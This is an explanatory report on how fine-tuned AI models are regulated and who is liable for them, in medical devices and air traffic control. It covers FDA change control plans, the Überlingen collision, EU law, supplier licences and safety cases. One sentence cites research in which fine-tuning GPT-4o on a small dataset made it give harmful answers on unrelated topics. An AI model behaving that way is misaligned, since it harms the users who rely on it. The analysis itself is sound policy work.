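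These error rates are tolerable because the devices have a narrow use. A scan that the device misses is still read in its normal turn, and a false alert takes a specialist a short time to check, though other patients wait slightly longer. The four-condition device took 50 seconds on average to send an alert, while the earlier Aidoc device it was compared with took 11 seconds. The extra delay matters little in a queue of scans, but a readback alert that arrived after 50 seconds would be useless.

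### What a change control plan contains

Neither Aidoc clearance appears to include permission for later retraining. A manufacturer seeks this permission by submitting a predetermined change control plan with its application. FDA's current guidance on these plans is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a reissue of a December 2024 document. The plans are optional and still uncommon. Innolitics found that only 12 of the 86 authorisations in the second quarter of 2026 referred to one.

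A plan has three parts:

1. The manufacturer lists each planned change and the performance it expects afterwards. It states whether software or a person will make the change, how often, and whether every customer will get the same version.
2. For each change, the manufacturer writes a protocol. This covers how it will collect and label new data, how it will retrain the model, which tests the new version must pass and how it will release the update and inform users.
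3. The manufacturer assesses the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and what happens if it makes all of them.

The changes must be specific enough to test and keep the device within its intended use. The FDA (2024) gives examples such as retraining on new data of the same type, accepting images from another make of scanner, or improving performance for a patient group the clearance already covers.

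The protocol must set the pass marks before the manufacturer sees any results. If a new version fails, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release it. It may repeat the test only if it finds that the cause of the failure had nothing to do with the plan. Without this rule, a manufacturer could keep testing until a version passed by chance. If a poor model had a 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of five such models would pass is about 41%.

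The FDA also wants the tests to compare each new version with both the original device and the previous version, so that small losses don't add up. If each version were compared only with the previous one and could be two percentage points less sensitive, five updates could lower sensitivity by ten points without any of them failing the tests.

A manufacturer that departs from its plan may be selling the device illegally. It usually needs a new clearance before it can release the change.

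### Retraining on a new hospital's scans

Suppose a company sells a fine-tuned model that flags collapsed lungs in adults' CT scans. A new customer's scanners produce noisier images, and the model misses too many cases there. The company's plan allows retraining on scans from new hospitals if the new version meets two conditions:

- At the new hospital, the 95% lower limits on sensitivity and specificity must both be above 90%.
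- On a sealed set of scans from the original hospitals, neither measure may be more than two points below the original device's result.

The company collects scans from the new hospital and sets aside 300 positive and 300 negative ones for testing, from patients who don't appear in the training data. The retrained model flags 285 of the positive scans, a sensitivity of 95%. The lower limit is

0.95 − 1.645√(0.95 × 0.05 / 300) = 0.929

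so it passes. It also leaves 288 of the negative scans alone, which gives a specificity of 96% and a lower limit of 94.1%.

On the original hospitals' 400 positive scans, however, the original device flagged 380 (95%) and the retrained one flagged 368 (92%). Regression tests are meant to catch this kind of side effect. The three-point drop breaks the second condition, so the company can't release the update to all its customers, even though it would help the new customer.

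The company could limit the retrained version to the new hospital only if its plan had provided for local versions and stated when they were justified. Local versions would leave the other hospitals' model unchanged, but if 50 hospitals each had their own version, there would be 50 models to test and monitor. The FDA requires a new device identifier for each new version and recommends that labels describe changes made for a particular site. After an incident, investigators need to know exactly which model was running.

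The table shows how the rules would probably apply to other changes the company might want.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Retrain on adult scans from a new hospital and pass every test | Release under the plan and keep a record |
| Accept a new make of scanner that the plan lists | Release under the plan if the tests pass |
| Use one radiologist to label the test scans when the protocol requires three | Departure from the plan, so probably a new submission |
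| Flag collapsed lungs in children | New submission |
| Look for rib fractures too | New submission |
| Remove apparently normal scans from the radiologist's queue | New submission |

The last change might need no retraining, but it would be the most dangerous in the table, because a missed collapsed lung would no longer reach a radiologist. FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025) sets a similar boundary in its example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers with the help of a drug. The manufacturer may retrain the software to work 20% faster if it stays accurate, but must apply again to use the system with a different dose of the drug.

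### An insulin app with a language model

At least one device with a language model already has a change control plan in force. In June 2026 UpDoc announced clearance for an app that helps people with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026) reports that the company calls it the first cleared software device in which patients interact directly with a large language model.

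Patients can tell the app about their blood glucose, meals and symptoms by voice or text. A clinician sets the starting dose, the maximum dose and the rules for adjusting it, and the software calculates each instruction from those settings. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* interprets the public record as describing a conversational layer around rule-based dosing. The design is similar to using a simple program to limit a drone model, except that here the model never proposes the dose.

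There is little published evidence about the conversation. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* marks clinical studies as "not applicable". It describes software tests and trials in which patients and clinicians completed critical tasks safely, but gives no error rate for the language model. Even correct dosing rules can produce a wrong dose if the app records the wrong number. If a patient said their glucose was 115 and the app recorded 150, the calculation would start from a reading that was too high, much as a misheard digit corrupted commands in Mekerishvili's study.

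UpDoc's change control plan lists five groups of changes, although the text refers to six. The changes include a higher maximum dose setting, newly approved insulins, new languages and new ways to enter data. Every software test must pass, the dosing must remain deterministic, and data from a new source must exactly match what a patient would have typed.

The plan does not cover replacing or retraining the language model. It lists adding Spanish or Mandarin as a user interface improvement, alongside changes to icons and layouts, but a language model may understand numbers and symptoms less reliably in one language than in another. A careful test of a new language would therefore have to include both glucose readings spoken by native speakers and a check of the translated screens.

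### When the base model belongs to another company

Aidoc derived its devices from its own foundation model, so it decides when that model changes. UpDoc may not have that control. According to IntuitionLabs' *FDA Clears First LLM as a Medical Device*, UpDoc described a platform in 2024 that used OpenAI's GPT-4 and several Google models. However, the FDA's summary doesn't name the models in the cleared version.

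In August 2026, the FDA asked for advice on this problem in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that sets no policy. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that a supplier's model may determine what a device refuses to answer and how it formats its output. If the supplier updates the model, it might refuse to discuss a patient's symptoms, or write "115 mg/dL" where the device's software expects "115", even though the device's manufacturer changed nothing.

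If the supplier runs the model on its own computers, the manufacturer may have to detect such a change by testing. It could ask the model the same 500 questions every day, but if an update introduced an error on one input in 1,000, this test would have about a 61% chance of missing it. A contract requiring the supplier to keep each version fixed and announce replacements would protect the manufacturer much better.

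A downloaded model is easier to control, because the manufacturer can keep its copy for as long as it likes. Moving to a newer version still requires repeating much of the work, because adding the old LoRA correction to the new model's weights would produce a combination that nobody has trained or tested.

If a supplier withdraws a model, the device manufacturer has to replace it before the notice period ends. The FDA took 112 days to clear Aidoc's 11-condition device, according to the listing *K252970 BriefCase-Triage*. If the supplier gave six months' notice and the replacement needed a review of that length, the manufacturer would have little more than two months to fine-tune a new model, test it and write the application. A change control plan might shorten this process, and Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*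 (2026) reports that the FDA is considering such plans for some anticipated changes. However, the manufacturer would find it hard to write a specific plan for a model that the supplier hasn't built yet.

The FDA has also suggested a voluntary master file, through which a supplier would give the agency confidential information about a base model. Reviewers could consult the file when a manufacturer applied to sell a device built on that model. This could partly fill the gap in EASA's process, where a provider can't document training data it has never seen. But according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), the file would not authorise the model for any use, and the manufacturer would still have to show that its device was safe and effective. Suppliers might also see little reason to take part, since medical devices are a small share of their business.

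### What air traffic control could borrow

An air navigation service provider could write a similar plan for a fine-tuned readback checker. It might list retraining for new waypoints, airlines and radios, and set limits on missed errors and false alerts on both new and old recordings. The plan would not cover using the checker in another country, using its model to advise on manoeuvres, or relying on the checker to justify busier sectors.

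Shadow deployment, one of the tests the FDA is considering for generative AI, would also transfer well to air traffic control. It means running a device on real cases without letting its output affect anyone's care. A provider could run the new checker on live radio beside the old one and hide the new one's alerts from controllers. At the 2% readback error rate that Helmke and colleagues reported, a centre with 10,000 exchanges a day would have about 200 errors a day, or 1,400 a week, compared with 87 in the Icelandic test. Staff would still have to find them, and if they checked only the exchanges on which the two versions disagreed, they would miss the errors that both overlooked.

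The sample sizes used for medical devices would be too small for a model that gives instructions to aircraft. A test of 280 scans can show that a device finds most collapsed lungs, but not that a dangerous failure happens less than once in ten million hours. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a generative AI device goes on sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards. That might suit a tool for searching procedures, but if a model that separates aircraft had a problem, the first sign of it could be a collision.

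A fault shared across many sites is also more dangerous in air traffic control than in medicine. A bad update to a cloud-based medical device can reach many hospitals at once, but radiologists still read every scan, and a delay for one patient doesn't usually endanger the next. If a controlling model failed in every sector at the same time, controllers would have to take over all the traffic at once. They couldn't reduce the load by sending aircraft to a neighbouring sector, because that sector would have the same fault.

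A provider could limit this risk by updating one quiet sector first and keeping the old version ready to run. Running different versions of a readback checker in neighbouring sectors would do little harm. But models that controlled traffic would have to hand aircraft to each other, so the provider would also need to test the old and new versions together before using them in neighbouring sectors.

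## Who answers for the adapted model

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. The Russian crew had followed a Swiss controller's instruction instead of the advice from their collision-avoidance system, TCAS. Over the next 13 years, investigators and courts examined the crews, the controller, his managers, the Swiss air navigation service provider Skyguide, the German state and the American makers of TCAS.

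If a fine-tuned model had contributed to the collision, they would also have had to examine the company that adapted it and the company that trained the base model. EU law puts most of the responsibility for using such a model safely on the air navigation service provider, which may know very little about how the base model was trained.

### How investigators and courts divided the blame

Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, found two immediate causes in its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004). The controller noticed the conflict too late to keep the aircraft properly separated, and the Russian crew then acted against the advice from TCAS. That advice came only seven seconds after the controller's instruction, and he didn't know about it.

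Other people's decisions had left the controller in a weak position. For years, Skyguide's managers had tolerated one of the two night controllers resting when traffic was light, so he was working alone at two desks, on two radio frequencies, while a delayed airliner approached a nearby airport. Technicians were reorganising the radar system, which had removed the visual conflict alert from his screen. The direct telephone lines were out of service, so a controller in Karlsruhe who saw the conflict two minutes before the collision couldn't get through to warn him. The written notices about the work didn't explain how it would affect the equipment, and nobody had assessed the risks.

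The BFU also criticised the rules on TCAS as incomplete and partly contradictory. The Russian airline's rules prohibited manoeuvres against TCAS advice, but its manual also described air traffic control as having the highest priority in avoiding collisions.

German law bars the BFU from assigning blame, so that was left to the courts. SKYbrary's *B752/T154, Skyguide, Uberlingen Germany, 2002* (2022) describes the Swiss criminal trial of eight Skyguide employees for negligent manslaughter. In September 2007 the judge gave three managers suspended one-year prison sentences and the leader of the maintenance project a suspended fine. The judge acquitted the other four, including the controller who had been resting, partly because working alone in light traffic was common practice. Prosecutors had not charged the head of Skyguide, on the grounds that he was unaware of the circumstances and not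 directly responsible. A man who had lost family members in the collision killed the controller on duty in 2004, before the trial.

*The Überlingen Case* (Starrantino and Finocchiaro, 2012) notes that the convicted employees could have fixed known safety problems but failed to. It presents the judgment as part of a shift in criminal blame from the people closest to an accident towards management.

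Skyguide settled with victims' families out of court. In 2006 a court in Konstanz held the German state responsible for Skyguide's actions because Skyguide, a Swiss company, had been controlling German airspace. The court ordered Germany to compensate the Russian airline. Germany appealed but settled with the airline in 2013, so no higher court decided whether a state must answer for a foreign provider.

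Relatives of 30 victims also sued the makers of TCAS, Honeywell and ACSS, in Barcelona, where the Russian aircraft had been due to land. In *Sentencia 649/2014* (2015), Spain's supreme court applied the law of each company's home state. It excused them for the design of TCAS because they could sell only the version that the aviation authorities had approved, but it held them liable for inadequate instructions. Rodríguez Fernández (2015) explains in *La responsabilidad internacional del fabricante por productos* that the pilots' guide didn't make clear that TCAS takes priority over a controller. The court halved the damages against ACSS because Swiss air traffic control shared the blame. Arizona law allowed that reduction, but New Jersey law, which governed the claim against Honeywell, did not.

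The court held that if a product exists to prevent harm and a defect stops it from doing so, its maker can be liable even though someone else created the danger. So a company whose readback checker missed a wrong altitude couldn't escape liability just by pointing out that the pilot made the mistake.

### What each party knows and can test

The table covers an adapted model from its original training to its use in a control room. The last column gives the main duties in the EU.

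| Party | What it knows | What it can test | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-model maker | The original training data and methods | The base model's general abilities and safety | Give documentation to companies that build on the model, with exemptions for open-source models |
| Downstream developer | The fine-tuning data, settings and failed runs | The adapted model against its base model | Document the changes if they are large enough; compensate people harmed by a defect if it counts as a manufacturer |
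| Equipment manufacturer | The software and hardware around the model | The finished product on the operational computer | Show that the equipment meets its technical requirements |
| Air navigation service provider | Its sectors, procedures, staff and radio conditions | The tool in use by its own controllers | Assess the safety of the change and monitor the results |
| Controller | The traffic at that moment | A single output, if there is time | Follow procedures and report incidents |
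| Regulator | Applicants' evidence and incidents at several providers | Mostly the evidence, and seldom the model itself | Approve equipment and oversee providers |

One organisation can have several of these roles. If a provider downloads Qwen3-8B, fine-tunes it on its own recordings and installs it, the provider is also the downstream developer and the equipment manufacturer. It then knows everything in the table except how Alibaba trained the base model.

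The controller has the least opportunity to check the system. In Zurich, nothing on the controller's screen showed that the visual alert was missing, and a readback checker could also stop working without warning. EU rules on incident reporting protect staff who report honest mistakes, but not those who wilfully break the rules or show serious disregard for an obvious risk. That protection matters for an AI tool because controllers' reports may be the first sign of a fault that the tests missed.

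### Changes and equipment in European air traffic control

Regulation (EU) 2017/373 requires a provider of air traffic services to assess the safety of every change to its functional system, which includes people and procedures as well as equipment. The provider sets safety criteria for the change and must then give a complete, documented argument that the system will meet them and continue to meet them. Adding a readback checker would be such a change, and so would replacing its weights after retraining.

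The provider must notify its supervisory authority, which decides whether to review the assessment. That decision depends on how severe the consequences could be and how likely the argument is to be complex or unfamiliar to the provider. A first language model would be unfamiliar to almost any provider, so a review is likely if the model could affect safety. If the authority reviews the change, the provider must wait for its approval.

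An assessment of this kind for the maintenance work in Zurich should have listed the visual alert and the telephone lines that the controller was about to lose. For a fine-tuned model, a comparable change might be a supplier's update to the speech recogniser, which engineers could regard as routine even though it makes the readback checker downstream less accurate.

A separate regulation, (EU) 2023/1768, covers the equipment. EASA has to certify equipment that supports communication between controllers and pilots, or that enables controllers to separate aircraft or prevent collisions. Other equipment needs only a declaration by an approved design organisation or a statement of compliance, which the provider can sometimes issue itself. A model that advises on manoeuvres would probably need a certificate. It is less clear whether a readback checker would, because it is meant to catch errors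 that could lead to a collision, but controllers can separate aircraft without it.

A certificate doesn't replace the provider's own assessment, because it can show that a checker works as specified but not that a particular centre has enough staff to handle the alerts, or that controllers there will keep heeding them. Until EASA makes its planned amendments, neither regulation has requirements specific to fine-tuned models.

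### How the AI Act reaches aviation

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, including risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. It applies them to aviation mainly through Article 108. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 108*, these requirements "shall be taken into account" when the European Commission writes aviation rules on AI safety components. The duty therefore falls on the Commission, and a company that fine-tunes a model for controllers has to follow the resulting aviation rules, which EASA is still drafting.

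The EU amended the Act in July 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) keeps aviation's own approval system and makes what it calls a technical correction. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* lists seven more articles of the aviation regulation that now include the duty to take the requirements into account. Two of them, Articles 50 and 53, concern air traffic controllers and their training.

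The amendments also postponed the obligations for high-risk AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028 and changed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A readback checker would meet the first condition. A flow-management tool like SMART is harder to classify. The new law's introduction excludes systems meant only for service efficiency, but the tool's developer would still have to consider whether a failure could endanger people.

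Because the Act treats aviation separately, an air navigation service provider that adapts another company's model probably can't use Article 25 to make that company answer its questions. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes Article 25, under which a company that gives an AI system a new, high-risk purpose becomes its provider and the original provider must cooperate. Only a few of the Act's articles apply directly to high-risk aviation products, and Article 25 isn't one of them. The Act's list of those products also covers mainly drones and the equipment that controls them, so software for air traffic controllers may not count as high-risk at all.

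### When fine-tuning creates a new model provider

The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose AI models. The European Commission usually counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate language or images and took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train. A company that fine-tunes such a model can become a provider itself if it changes the model significantly. The Commission's *General FAQ* sets the threshold for a significant change at fine-tuning that uses one third of the computation used to train the original model, but this guideline doesn't bind the courts.

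Chang and colleagues' readback and instruction models show how far a typical LoRA run falls below that. In its full guidelines, the European Commission (2025) describes two ways to estimate training computation, one based on the hardware and one on the model's architecture. The hardware method suits the fine-tuning run, which took about an hour and a half on one graphics card:

computation = number of cards × seconds × operations per second

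If the card performed 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly the peak for a fast data-centre card, the 5,400-second run used at most 5.4 × 10¹⁸ operations.

For the original training of Qwen3-8B, the usual architecture-based estimate is

computation ≈ 6 × weights × training tokens

Alibaba reported training the Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. That gives:

- original training: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (3.6 × 10¹³) ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations
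- one third of that: about 5.8 × 10²³
- threshold divided by the LoRA run: about 107,000

The same card would need to run for about 18 years to reach the threshold. Freshfields explains that if a developer can't find out or estimate the original figure, the Commission uses a third of 10²³ as the threshold for an ordinary general-purpose model. The LoRA run would still be about 6,000 times too small.

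Even a company above the threshold would have only limited duties. It would document its changes and new training data, not the whole model. A high threshold makes sense for the Commission's goal of sparing small developers paperwork.

But computation is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. Betley and colleagues needed only 6,000 examples to make GPT-4o give harmful answers on subjects unrelated to those examples. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), the Commission still expects case-by-case assessment, and developers should consider whether they have changed a model's generality, capability or systemic risk. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) argues that the Act doesn't define a model clearly enough for such assessments, leaving it unclear whether anyone is responsible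 for certain modified models.

The base-model maker's documentation could help fill the gap. According to the Commission's FAQ, makers must tell downstream companies about a model's intended tasks, its technical specifications, and the type, origin and selection of its training data. But makers of open-source models are exempt from this unless the model poses systemic risk, and much of the research on air traffic control uses models that anyone can download. Open-source makers must still publish a summary of the training content, though for models released before 2 August 2025, such as Qwen3-8B, they have until August 2027 to do so. A model that only transcribes speech, such as Whisper, may not be general enough to fall under these rules.

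### Product liability from 9 December 2026

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems and cloud services, as a product, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026). An injured person must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless.

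The directive's test for modified products differs from the AI Act's. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) explains that anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control, and puts it back on the market, counts as its manufacturer. The test depends on how the change affects the product's purpose and risks, regardless of how much computation it took. Turning a general language model into a readback checker changes both. The same LoRA run could therefore use 100,000 times less computation than the AI Act's threshold and still make the company a manufacturer. A provider that develops a checker for its own control room can also be a manufacturer, because the definition includes companies that make products for their own use.

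The company that trained the base model could share the liability. Mondaq's *Who's Liable Now?* lists component makers among the parties that injured people can sue. However, the directive excludes free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If the base model qualifies for that exclusion, the company that builds it into a commercial product may be liable alone. It isn't clear whether a cloud company that gives away a model to attract customers is acting commercially, so courts would have to decide.

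A passenger would find it very hard to prove a defect in a model with eight billion weights, so the directive shifts some of the burden of proof to the defendant. Mondaq's *The New Product Liability Directive* explains that courts will presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence, or if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage. The manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption. Pleading ignorance would therefore help a manufacturer less than it helped the head of Skyguide. A company that kept no record of its fine-tuning data or test failures would struggle to explain an accident.

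A missed error wouldn't automatically prove a defect. If the manufacturer stated that its checker detects 94% of wrong readbacks, users should expect it to miss some. A claimant would have a better case if the checker missed far more errors in readbacks spoken with a particular accent, and the manufacturer knew this but hadn't warned the provider.

Retraining can also change which law applies. Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* warns that a substantial modification after 9 December can bring an older product under the new rules. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) says that a manufacturer that can still send updates keeps the product within its control. The manufacturer may therefore be liable for later faults it could have corrected.

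Only individuals can claim under the directive, so an airline couldn't use it to recover the cost of an aircraft. The directive also covers only products, and a controller's wrong instruction is part of a service. Such claims depend on national law. In 2025 the Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate law on AI liability, according to *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026). Each member state must also write the new directive into its own law. Only Hungary had done so by June, and Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December.

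### What suppliers' terms say

Makers of base models generally try to leave the risk of safety-critical use with the user. In its Whisper documentation, OpenAI advises against using the model in high-risk settings where transcription errors could seriously affect decisions, and urges developers to test it thoroughly for their own use. It licenses the model "as is", without a warranty. Alibaba released Qwen3-8B under the Apache 2.0 licence, which also provides no warranty and makes users responsible for deciding whether the software is suitable.

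Meta goes further in its acceptable use policy for Llama 3.1, which prohibits using the model to operate critical infrastructure or transportation technologies where this creates a risk of death or injury. Chang and colleagues could fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B for research on readbacks, but a provider wanting to install the result in a control room would need to ask Meta whether the policy allows it. Choosing another base model would be safest.

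Such terms settle claims between the companies that agreed to them. They don't bind an injured passenger, and the Product Liability Directive bars manufacturers from excluding their liability to victims by contract. A general warning may not be enough for a court. The makers of TCAS lost a case in Spain because they had left out a specific instruction about whose command takes priority. A developer who reads "Not for high-risk use" knows to be careful, but not that Whisper can produce words during silence, or at what noise level it becomes unreliable at transcribing digits.

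A provider with enough buying power can negotiate better terms, such as notice before any update, access to earlier versions, a list of known weaknesses and help after an incident. A downloaded model may come with only a licence and no contract to negotiate.

### One agency in the United States

In most of Europe, a national authority supervises an air traffic control provider that is legally or at least functionally separate from it. In the United States, the FAA both provides the service and oversees it. Its Air Traffic Organization runs the control centres, and a separate office, the Air Traffic Safety Oversight Service, checks their safety. Both answer to the same administrator, who may also have promised Congress or the airlines that a new tool will reduce delays. However, keeping both roles in one agency can speed up the exchange of information.

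People harmed by a federal controller's negligence can sue the government under the Federal Tort Claims Act, but generally can't sue the controller personally. The act has an exception for decisions that involve policy judgement. A claim that a controller gave the wrong altitude would be fairly conventional. If the claim were that the FAA should never have introduced an AI tool, the government could argue that this was a policy choice the court can't review.

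The supplier may have a defence too. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a military helicopter, the US Supreme Court protected contractors from some claims over design defects. The protection applies only if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government about any dangers that only the supplier knew of. Courts disagree about whether the defence covers civilian contracts. Like the Spanish judgment, it protects an approved design but gives suppliers a reason to disclose what they know. A specification such as "use AI to reduce delays" would probably be too vague to protect the supplier.

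### Responsibility with the deployer

The argument for holding the air navigation service provider responsible is that it decides how the model is used. Alibaba can't know whether a provider will use Qwen3-8B to search old recordings or to alert controllers during a shift, and a mistake would have very different consequences in each case. The provider can also limit the model, train its staff, and stop using it. If it can't get enough evidence about a model, it can buy something else. European law already holds the provider responsible for changes to air traffic systems.

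The problem with this position is that a provider can be responsible for a fault it had no means of finding. *Regulating AI Agents* warns that shifting risk management from software makers to users works badly if the users lack practical control. A provider could meet every legal duty and still miss a hidden weakness like the one in Dubiński and colleagues' models. Making the provider pay for an accident would compensate the victims, but it wouldn't give the provider the information it needs to prevent another.

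### Responsibility with the model maker

The maker could find some of those faults, since it has the training data, the earlier versions and its own test results. Correcting them in the original model would also protect every company that builds on it. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) expect that regulators will have to require model makers to reduce the risks from later modifications, for instance by adding safeguards or restricting what others can change. They would add duties for downstream developers only where those developers can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

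But Williams and colleagues accept that a maker can't predict every modification, and that strict liability for other people's changes could lead makers to forbid too much. Meta's ban on transportation uses may be an early sign of this. A maker that has released its weights also can't see who has downloaded them, withdraw a faulty copy or check that a developer used sensible labels. If Chang and colleagues' training examples had contained a systematic mistake about runway numbers, Alibaba could have done nothing about it.

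Williams and colleagues are mostly concerned with dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, where a downstream developer may face no other regulator. A developer in aviation does face one. One of their case studies is the certification of modified aircraft. When a company other than the original manufacturer makes a major change to an aircraft, it must get its own approval for the change and show that the modified aircraft still meets the rules. Under a similar rule for fine-tuning, the company that adapts a model would be responsible for its change and for how the change affects the rest of the model. But an aircraft modifier starts from a design that a regulator has already approved, whereas nobody has approved Qwen3-8B for any use.

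### Sharing it through disclosure and a safety case

A regulator could require each party to disclose what it knows, and have the provider combine this information in a safety case, instead of choosing one party to answer for the model. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Regulation 2017/373 already requires a very similar argument. The table shows part of a safety case for a readback checker.

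| Claim | Who can supply the evidence |
|---|---|
| Controllers miss fewer wrong readbacks with the checker than without it | The provider, from trials with its own controllers |
| Controllers notice when the checker stops working | The provider and the equipment manufacturer |
| The adapted model finds enough errors in new recordings from the sector | The downstream developer, using the provider's recordings |
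| The installed weights are identical to the tested ones | The equipment manufacturer |
| The test recordings were not in the base model's training data | The base-model maker, or the provider if it uses newer recordings |
| The base-model maker knows of no weakness that would affect this use | Only the base-model maker |

Writing the claims down separately makes it easier to spot missing evidence before an accident and to divide responsibility after one. If the installed weights differed from the tested ones, the manufacturer would have to explain why. If the maker had concealed a known weakness, the provider could show that it had asked.

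A safety case can also become a paper exercise in which each organisation relies on the others. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case for the Ministry of Defence, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case had missed the dangers that probably caused the fire. The people involved had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and all three organisations had failed to check the work properly. A fine-tuned model could involve five or six organisations, and they could similarly assume that it is safe because its base model is widely used.

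Sharing the work is still the best of these arrangements, provided that one organisation answers for the whole argument. The provider should do so, because it decides whether to switch the tool on. The others should be liable for the accuracy and completeness of what they disclose, and the regulator should itself check the evidence for the claims that would be most dangerous if wrong. The provider also needs a rule for questions that a supplier won't answer. It could treat each one as a possible fault and allow only uses in which that fault would do little harm. For example, if the base-model maker won't answer questions about known weaknesses, the provider might use the model to search past recordings for wrong readbacks, but not to give instructions to aircraft.
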